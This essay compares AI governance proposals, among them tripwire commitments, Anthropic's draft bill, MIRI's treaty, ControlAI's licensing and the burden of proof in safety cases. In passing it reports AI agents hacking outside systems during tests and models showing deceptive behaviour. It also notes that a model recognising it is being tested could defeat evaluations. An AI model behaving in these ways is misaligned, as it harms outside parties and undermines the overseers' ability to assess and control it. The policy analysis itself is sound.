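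People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on a condition that would trigger restrictions. Someone who thinks a weapons-capable model is decades away gives up nothing by promising to restrict one, and someone who expects it next year gets the restriction in time. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists recommended such if-then commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that the most powerful nations sign such a commitment and check each other's compliance. Support may fade once the promise becomes hard to keep, however, because people who signed thinking the condition would never arise may then decide that the threshold was wrong.

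Tripwires are also easier to correct than a licensing system. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for releasing early versions of safety measures and improving them, as companies do with AI products. A company can publish a rough tripwire and fix it the next year, whereas a licensing agency has to tell its first applicants what they must prove, which nobody has settled for general models.

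Restraining AI development has its own risks, and allowing development until a tripwire is crossed at least postpones them. Carlsmith supports being able to stop AI development, but worries that an international system for doing so would concentrate power or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments.

### From company promises to law

By the time Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines, but nobody could enforce them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fines large developers that don't follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic endorsed the law because it would formalise what leading companies already did and would exempt smaller ones. Each company still sets its own tripwires and can change them.

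In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision is understandable, because a company that stops alone can't stop its competitors, but it is a serious setback for voluntary commitments. An if-then commitment has little force if the company doesn't have to halt when its safeguards aren't ready. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited this decision.

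Anthropic has since slowed down by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model and said that no incident had prompted it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction, but his group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

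Another complaint is that people keep moving the tripwires. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments someone might have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and nobody paused. A threshold from 2020 might have been too low, since its author would have known much less about these systems. But a company with a model to sell is badly placed to judge whether its old threshold was too cautious.

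The European Union's AI Act takes part of this decision away from companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to train the model. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems during tests, some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such tests.

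The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may well notice a dangerous capability, but hiring them doesn't commit a company to stop development if they do.

Two companies had proposed compulsory federal rules that June. OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluators couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block dangerous deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control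 and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress to show what its framework might look like as law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning, and that outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

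The department itself couldn't halt a model. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The imaginary company's automated researcher would probably not meet this test. The ability to speed up AI research isn't an imminent threat to anyone, although ControlAI and MIRI both regard it as a route to superintelligence.

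Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks dangerous models would probably become harder to stop than they are now.

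Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set standards for evaluators, though he thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and automated AI research. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, backed an earlier version because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, gave a fuller reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from Californian law and that Anthropic was willing to reconsider them. He defended the courts' role because the power to halt a model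 is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic would also rewrite the limits on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that a judge can issue such an order without notifying the employer, and that a model able to do irreversible harm should likewise be taken offline before the case is argued. Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse, since an export-control directive earlier in 2026 led it to take two models offline for everyone. A power to suspend a model for a few days, followed immediately by a court hearing, would address the risks of both irreversible harm and abuse better than the draft does.

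### Objections to licensing itself

Some critics would object to licences however well an agency ran them, partly because licences favour companies that are already large. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. If approval cost $20 million, for example, it would take 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year and 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Established companies would also have more influence over the rules. Khan warns that an agency which keeps updating its standards is continuously open to influence from whichever party before it has the most technical skill. Public subsidies would help small applicants with the cost of approval but would not reduce this influence.

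A licence also forbids an activity before anyone has done anything wrong. American courts are especially suspicious of this when the activity is speech, and call it prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law and held that a censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against a licence requirement for publishing encryption software. It then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

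No court has settled whether a model's weights count as speech. The argument that they do is strongest for people who want to publish weights or research, and weaker for a company that trains a model privately and sells access to it. Anthropic's draft bill would be less vulnerable to this argument than a licensing requirement, because it makes the government go to court.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules would apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, and they expect this to cover five to ten American firms. Regulators would look at the whole organisation, including how it protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Banks and insurers already work under similar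 rules, partly because their products change too quickly for regulators to write separate rules for each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies according to their spending would spare start-ups from needing a licence. It would also cover a company that used one model to design a much cheaper successor, even if the successor took too little computation to need a licence under ControlAI's scheme. But a small company that found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply would not be covered until its spending grew. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so a government could adopt their proposal and still require large developers to get permission for dangerous work.

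### Whether a tripwire comes too late

Supporters of layered regimes mainly object that a tripwire takes effect only once a dangerous model exists, by which time its developer may be using it or a thief may have copied it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous properties would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. Rules that apply only at release make the problem worse. One reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope that everyone could stop there.

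The best answer is to set the tripwire well short of the danger and test for it during training. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests each time a model's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It set the warning level at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. Suppose a training run uses computation at a steady rate and a test on day 10 finds the model just short of the warning level. The next test comes on day 40 and the danger on day 60, which leaves 20 days to stop. A law could fix the warning levels so that companies couldn't drop them later. Governments could meanwhile prepare the means to enforce a halt, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes".

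This view is reasonable if capabilities grow gradually and somebody can estimate where the danger begins. But a better training method could take a model past both the warning level and the danger level between two tests.

An early tripwire may also require a halt sooner than its supporters would like. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, so it might already have passed a more cautious one. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his principles for legislation now include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Supporters of tripwires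 who think that is premature need to say which test result would change their minds, and to set that threshold early enough that a company could still stop.

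## Who must prove what at each layer

A tripwire has no effect until someone shows that a model has crossed it, so the law has to specify who must show this and how strong their evidence must be. The proposals differ on these rules, and most change them from one layer to the next.

In the table, "free" work needs no permission in advance, and "halted" refers to work that an authority wants to stop. The last column shows what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

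| Status | Proposal | Who must show what | Standard | Who decides | If nobody can show anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ControlAI's plan, without a safety case | Developer: the model won't use dangerous capabilities | A "robust" argument | Regulator | The model is illegal |
| Prohibited | Scher and colleagues, above 10^24 FLOP | Applicant for an exception: the project is safe | None stated | Director-General, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The ban stands |
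| Prohibited | Keep the Future Human, above 10^27 FLOP | Whoever wants a higher ceiling: it would be safe | Possibly mathematical proof | International agency | The ceiling stands |
| Prohibited | British bill | Prosecution: intent or recklessness | Criminal | Court | Acquittal |
| Prohibited | American bill | Prosecution: a banned characteristic and at least recklessness | Criminal | Court | Acquittal |
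| Licensed | ControlAI's plan, above 10^25 FLOP | Developer: an adequate plan for reducing risk | The Seoul commitments | Regulator | No training |
| Licensed | Scher and colleagues, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer: its code, data and estimated computation | Approved methods only; otherwise none stated | An American and a Chinese inspector | No training |
| Licensed | Keep the Future Human, systems with all three risky properties | Developer: the risk of major harm is below a set level | A guarantee | National authority | No release |
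| Licensed | American bill, after the pause | Company: its plans meet the rules | Not yet written | New federal department | No charter |
| Free | Scher and colleagues, below 10^22 FLOP | Nobody | None | Nobody | Training goes ahead |
| Free | British bill, with the required precautions | Home Secretary: the precautions are adequate and no stricter than necessary | Reasonable assurance | Home Secretary, who reports to Parliament | No precautions, so training goes ahead |
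| Free | Tripwire alone | Evaluators: the model has the named capability | The company's own threshold | Usually the company | Training goes ahead |
| Halted | ControlAI's plan | Regulator's board: not stated | None stated | The board | No halt |
| Halted | Scher and colleagues, pause order | Technical agency: worrying capabilities or behaviour | None stated | The agency | No halt, but a paused run stays paused |
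| Halted | Scher and colleagues, sabotage or military action | Attacking country: work aimed at superintelligence | "Credible evidence" | The attacking country | No attack |
| Halted | British bill, emergency direction | Home Secretary: a skill is near a dangerous level | Reasonable belief | Home Secretary | No halt |

Bans differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the British and American bills, prosecutors must prove their case before a company can be punished. Under MIRI's treaty and ControlAI's earlier plan, the company must persuade an official before it may proceed. A developer with ambiguous test results might therefore do better under a bill that provides for life imprisonment than under a treaty that only withholds an exception.

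Where the only rule is a tripwire, the company usually has to find the evidence against itself. The company commitments listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to run tests that don't underestimate a model's capabilities. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to prove danger in court, but much of its evidence would still come from evaluators paid by the developer.

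### What a presumption shifts

The burden of proof has two parts, producing evidence and persuading the court, and a presumption can shift either. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) compares two examples from American law. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary presumption only makes the other side produce some evidence. In some patent disputes over secret manufacturing processes, once the patent owner makes a good initial case, the manufacturer must prove that it used a different process. The article favours similar treatment for AI developers, because only they hold the records of how they trained their models. Their sole access to this information is also a good reason to make them prove safety.

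MIRI's treaty doesn't specify whether the presumption it creates can be rebutted. Under Article II, development that is unauthorised and breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The British law on posted letters includes the phrase "unless the contrary is proved", but Article II has no equivalent, so the assumption might be impossible to rebut. A hospital that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on X-rays without permission could then count as trying to build superintelligence, even if inspectors agreed that the model could only read X-rays.

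Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical is allowed depends on what it is for, but under MIRI's treaty, the purpose of a training run is inferred from its size. This inference is useful because purpose is hard to prove. A government caught training a huge model in secret could say that it was for weather forecasting. It would be fairer to let developers rebut the inference, with the burden of persuasion on them, since they have the model and the records.

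The clause may also reach further than intended. The "limits" in Article IV could mean only the caps, or also the need for approval in the middle band. On the second reading, a university that used 16 chips for eight days without seeking approval would be assumed to be building superintelligence. Naming the caps in Article II would solve this.

The British bill has a similar ambiguity. It presumes, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", that a developer who skipped a precaution was reckless. It also presumes that improving a listed skill carries a substantial risk, but ControlAI left the quoted words out of this second presumption. A court might conclude that the omission was deliberate and that no evidence could rebut the second presumption.

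A court might instead read an individual's defence as placing a lighter burden on the defendant. The bill requires a defendant "to show" innocence of intention, among other things. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the House of Lords thought a similar defence in drugs law should require the defendant only to raise the issue with some evidence, and prosecutors would then have to disprove the defence. One reason was that the offence carried a possible life sentence, as the British bill's main offences do.

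Under MIRI's proposal, the technical agency would presume that chip sales between members should be allowed and that sales to outsiders should be refused. Scher and colleagues don't say what evidence would be enough to overturn either presumption.

Transfers of chipmaking machines have no presumption of approval, even between members. The United States and China must both agree to each transfer, after considering whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. If either government is undecided, the sale fails, so in practice the seller bears the burden of proof. Scher and colleagues are stricter here because a chip is useful for only a few years. A country could join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

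### The evidence needed for an attack

Article XII lets a member country sabotage or bomb a data centre on "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The treaty doesn't define "credible", but the word usually means that evidence is worth taking seriously, which is a much lower standard than "more likely than not".

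Article II makes this standard even easier to meet. The attacking country needs only credible evidence of an unauthorised training run above the cap. Under the treaty, such a run is enough to establish the aim, so the country needs no separate evidence of what the other side wanted to build.

Under the treaty, an inspection is harder to arrange than an attack, at least on paper. Both require credible information, but the United States and China must both approve an inspection, whereas a single country can decide to attack. The treaty suggests steps to try before an attack, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but an inspection isn't among them. Countries should have to offer one before attacking, unless the delay would be disastrous.

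An attack can begin on suspicion, but the target may need something close to proof to end it. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The attacker must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

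The case for a low standard is that proof might arrive only after someone had built a superintelligence. But mistakes would be serious. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, partly because of a soil sample that it said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Outside experts disputed this evidence, and nobody has shown that the factory made chemical weapons.

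### ControlAI's rule beside MIRI's

MIRI's presumption about aims affects only developers that break a limit, while ControlAI's safety-case rule also applies to those that have respected every limit. ControlAI's rule protects against dangerous small models, which MIRI's treaty leaves mostly unrestricted, but a student with an unusual, harmless model is presumed at fault until they show it is safe.

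The brief leaves unclear how much the student would have to prove. It bans systems "for which there are no safety cases" and defines a safety case as a set of *robust* arguments, so somebody has to judge whether the student's document is good enough. For a small model, the brief doesn't specify who would do this or when.

### How the burden can make a test useless

Some invented numbers show how much the burden matters. Suppose that 1% of all training runs would produce a dangerous model. A test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe, which gives these results:

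| Test result | Dangerous runs | Safe runs | Total | Chance that a run is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 | 80 ÷ 1,070 = 7.5% |
| Clean | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 | 20 ÷ 8,930 = 0.22% |

Most flagged runs are safe, because safe runs far outnumber dangerous ones. A flagged run has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, so if the regulator has to show that a run is more likely than not to be dangerous, all 10,000 runs go ahead, including the 100 dangerous ones.

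If the developer has to show that the risk is under 0.1%, the regulator refuses all 10,000 runs, including the 9,900 safe ones, because even a run with a clean test result has a 0.22% risk. Under either rule, the test is unnecessary because its result can't change the decision.

### How much risk to accept

A better standard would weigh the benefit of a safe run (*B*) against the loss from a dangerous one (*L*). If the chance of danger is *p*, allowing the run has an expected benefit of (1 − *p*) × *B* and an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The run is worth allowing if the expected benefit is larger, which is true when *p* is less than *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

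If the possible loss equals the benefit, the acceptable risk is 50%, the ordinary civil standard of proof. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the acceptable risk is 0.1%. In the example, stopping flagged runs and allowing clean ones makes sense if the loss is between about 12 and 445 times the benefit. Below that range, even flagged runs are worth allowing, and above it, a clean result isn't enough to justify a run.

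The acceptable risk also depends on whether a refusal is final. Suppose a safe run is worth $1 billion and a dangerous one would do $100 billion of damage. If refusal is permanent, the acceptable risk is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, so a clean run with a 0.22% risk should proceed. If the developer could instead wait six months for a test that settled the matter, refusal would cost only the $50 million lost to the delay. The acceptable risk would then fall to about 0.05%, and the same run should wait. A regulator can therefore reasonably demand more proof only when a better test is likely to become available.

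Human extinction is hard to fit into this formula. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that its severity would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would make the risk unacceptable. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth.

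This only partly helps. If a loss really is infinite, no finite cost of avoiding it is grossly disproportionate, so the company could never stop spending to reduce the risk. British safety regulators also use numerical limits, including a guideline that an industrial activity should not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. AI regulators would need a numerical limit too, and they would have to base it on rough estimates.

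### The argument over reversing the burden

Many people who want AI regulation think developers should have to prove safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which draws on nuclear safety, argues that developers should present evidence that risks are below a regulator's thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the responsibility on developers, partly to spare the businesses that build on their models. The idea has had support from industry. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND told the US Senate that they favoured licensing.

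Medicines are the most familiar precedent. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. At first, a company could begin selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object. Since 1962, companies have needed explicit approval and evidence that the drug works. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", even if they don't show that it is dangerous.

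American drug law is more lenient about research than about sales. A company can usually begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA stops it. This is reasonable for drugs because a trial exposes a limited number of patients, but a dangerous AI system could do harm before anyone sold it. Copying drug law directly would therefore apply the weaker rule to AI research, which may be the more dangerous stage.

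Nuclear licensing is closer in some ways. An American applicant bears the burden of proof but only has to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a company to build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit before regulators had decided it would be safe to operate. Justice Douglas dissented, warning that momentum would favour the company once it had spent millions. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Aguirre's 2025 plan risks the same momentum, since it makes training easier to approve than release. A half-trained model may also be dangerous already, whereas a reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled.

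The main practical objection is that proving a negative is hard. If a drug company gives its product to 3,000 patients and none has a particular reaction, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 would have it. An AI developer can't release 3,000 comparable models to see how many cause a catastrophe, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests and an understanding of how the model works.

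Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, makes a broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which criticises the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle calls for regulation whenever an activity might be harmful, even if the evidence is speculative. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by environmentalists and scientists, added that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein argues that the principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Refusing to approve a drug may protect patients from side effects, but may also let them die of the disease. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

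A ban on AI carries risks too, since delay can lead to deaths. In announcing an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, LawAI says that overregulation could forfeit the benefits of AI and that too little regulation could be disastrous for public safety, but that security and innovation are only sometimes in tension.

Sunstein's argument doesn't settle the case of superintelligence, because he makes an exception for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be terrible and nobody can say how likely it is, a government may reasonably take precautions against it, as long as it considers their downsides. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence fits this description. Their opponents can answer that advanced AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as pandemics, so a ban would create a catastrophic risk too.

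In the United States, a reversed burden could also be unconstitutional. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that if the courts treated AI licences as prior restraints on speech, the government would have to justify each refusal. It also suggests that content-neutral safety tests might be acceptable. But safety training can change a model's political leanings, so even neutral tests could lead to claims of censorship.

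Reversing the burden of proof seems justified for the largest general-purpose models, where the possible loss is greatest and the developer can afford to collect evidence. It is much harder to justify for small models. In either case, a careful developer must be able to meet the standard.

### Whether safety cases can bear the weight

A developer with the burden of proof would normally try to meet it with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator uses it to make a decision. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy even though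 it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had proved credible.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve. A company whose agents have broken into another company's computers can't claim that the agents are unable to hack. It has to argue that they are well controlled or trustworthy, which requires evidence of how they will behave as well as what they can do. The differences in ControlAI's wording matter here because all four arguments could show that a model *won't* use a dangerous capability, but only the first could show that it lacks one.

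Feakins and colleagues think most of the work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term without following enough of the method. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now develop them from the start of a design until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly considered what to argue once a model is finished. Feakins and colleagues note that a plane is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it doesn't crash in tests. This criticism supports requiring a safety case before training, as ControlAI does, but it also suggests that developers don't yet know how to write one.

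Safety cases can also fail in industries that have used them for decades. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm what it already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who had to show that the Nimrod was safe had assumed it was "safe anyway".

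Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator should also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to be used with them. The suggestion still seems sensible for AI, because a regulator that sees only the developer's argument might overlook the same faults as the developer. Paying someone to argue the other side would also cost little compared with a large training run.

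Safety cases are also poor at supporting claims of very low risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that extremely high confidence would be very hard to achieve, particularly for cyberattacks, because the technology is new and people use it in a vast and changeable world. A developer that claimed a risk below 0.1% would probably be overstating the precision of its estimate. A regulator could still use the safety case to find weaknesses in the developer's plan, but shouldn't approve or refuse a model because of very small differences in estimated risk.

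The official who reads a safety case may not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that companies now work under such time pressure, and use AI to produce so many documents, that the existence of a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. They propose that decision-makers should have to show their own understanding, for example by predicting what the system would do or by challenging the argument for its safety.

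Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They found it workable and thought it improved the safety case, but they haven't yet tried the tests of understanding on real decision-makers. They also found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which AI developers don't currently give their customers. Under ControlAI's application licence, a small business could therefore have to show that its product was safe when only its supplier had the evidence.

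### Training runs caught between two burdens

A single training run can fall under rules that put the burden of proof on different parties. Under ControlAI's plan, the imaginary company's run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP needs no licence, so the company doesn't have to show anyone a plan, but its model is illegal without a safety case. Suppose the safety case is mediocre. If the regulator reviews it, the company has to persuade the regulator and probably fails. If prosecutors charge the company, they presumably have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safety case was inadequate, and they probably fail too. A court could therefore acquit the company of building a model that the regulator forbids it to run. Requiring developers to file a short safety case for smaller general models would at least settle who judges it and when.

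MIRI's treaty has a similar problem in the middle band. The technical agency can give a safe project, such as a self-driving car, a presumption of approval. But the run also needs written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, who represent their governments rather than the agency and don't have to follow the presumption. The car maker could satisfy the agency and still be unable to start because one inspector wouldn't sign.

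A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval under the treaty, but it may still have to be verified. If a university rents chips in a monitored data centre for such a run, the agency can have them switched off when it can't verify what they are doing. Somebody therefore has to prove that the run is as small as the university says, though the university doesn't have to prove that its model is safe. Nobody would check if the university used 16 chips of its own.

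The outcome can also depend on whether a run is still going when the dispute begins. In the invented example, a flagged run has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that had to prove danger couldn't stop it, but if the run had already stopped, a developer that had to prove safety couldn't restart it on the same evidence.

### What evidence would change the result

More tests could help either side if their errors have different causes. Suppose the regulator in the example adds a second, independent test that is as accurate as the first. Of the 10,000 runs, 4 dangerous ones and 8,019 safe ones would pass both, so the risk for these runs is about 0.05%, which meets the developer's standard of 0.1%. A regulator trying to prove danger would need more than two tests, because a run that failed two would have a 39% chance of being dangerous, while one that failed three would have an 84%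 chance. These figures would be much too optimistic if the tests shared a weakness, such as a model's ability to recognise that it was being tested.

The two sides would also have to agree on how common dangerous runs are. If 5% were dangerous instead of 1%, a run that passed both tests would still have a 0.26% chance of being dangerous, and the developer would fail. Nobody knows the figure for a new kind of model. A developer could argue for a low figure by showing that its model closely resembled earlier ones that had proved harmless, while a regulator could argue for a high one if the model used an untried training method or had improved unexpectedly during training.

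Regulators could measure a test's accuracy with models known to have a dangerous ability. Researchers would train these models in a secure facility and mix them with harmless ones, and the regulator would count how many the evaluators caught. MIRI's treaty could allow this work under its exception for safety evaluations. The British bill, which accepts no good purpose as a defence, would probably make it a crime. An exemption would let the Home Secretary check how reliable a test was before using its result to shut down a company's research.

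## Whether training compute can mark the boundary between layers

Most of the proposals use training compute to decide which rules apply, because a developer can calculate it before a model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. When models are built with the same methods, using more compute predictably reduces their errors in training, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A cloud provider can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the code or the data. A developer that stays under the threshold by using less compute usually ends up with a weaker model. The threshold also spares small developers, because the compute needed to reach it is expensive.

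Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. An American executive order required reports on models trained with 10^26 operations, a threshold that no model then in use had reached.

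Heim and Koessler replied that this critique misjudged the purpose of a compute threshold. They agree that training compute is a crude guide to a model's capability and an even cruder guide to its risk. They think a threshold should only select which models a regulator examines, and that capability evaluations should then determine what the developer has to do.

This reply works much better for a licence than for a ban, because a threshold set too low means paperwork for some harmless projects under a licence but prohibits them under a ban. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on computation alone, as long as regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. A cap that lasts for decades needs better evidence that computation tracks danger and will continue to do so.

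### How quickly a threshold drifts

If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP *t* years from now will match the capability of a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a study of models built between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run at their cap of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 10^24 × 3^3, or 2.7 × 10^25, FLOP today.

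Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, then used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra computation raises capability. Among the leading models, capability at a fixed amount of computation was rising by about 0.3 units a year. Achieving a year's improvement with the old methods would have taken about six times the computation, but this multiple is very uncertain and ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the LLaMA family used.

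Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year for algorithmic progress, with an 80% chance that it is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20× per year, with an even wider range. It appeared the month after MIRI's draft treaty, which uses 3× per year.

| Yearly factor | Source | Worth of a 10^24 run after three years | Time until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run today |
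|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 2.0 years |
| 20 | MIRI | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |

The last column shows how long MIRI's free band would stay safely below its cap. By the end of that time, 16 unmonitored H100s could do in a week work that would take them two years with today's methods. By MIRI's comparison of H100s with home computers, a single home computer could do the same work in one to three years.

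All of these estimates come from a period when developers kept building larger models, which a cap would stop. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to see where the gains came from. At small scales, they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If progress under a cap were as slow as it was at small scales, the free band would take at least 11 years to catch up with today's cap.

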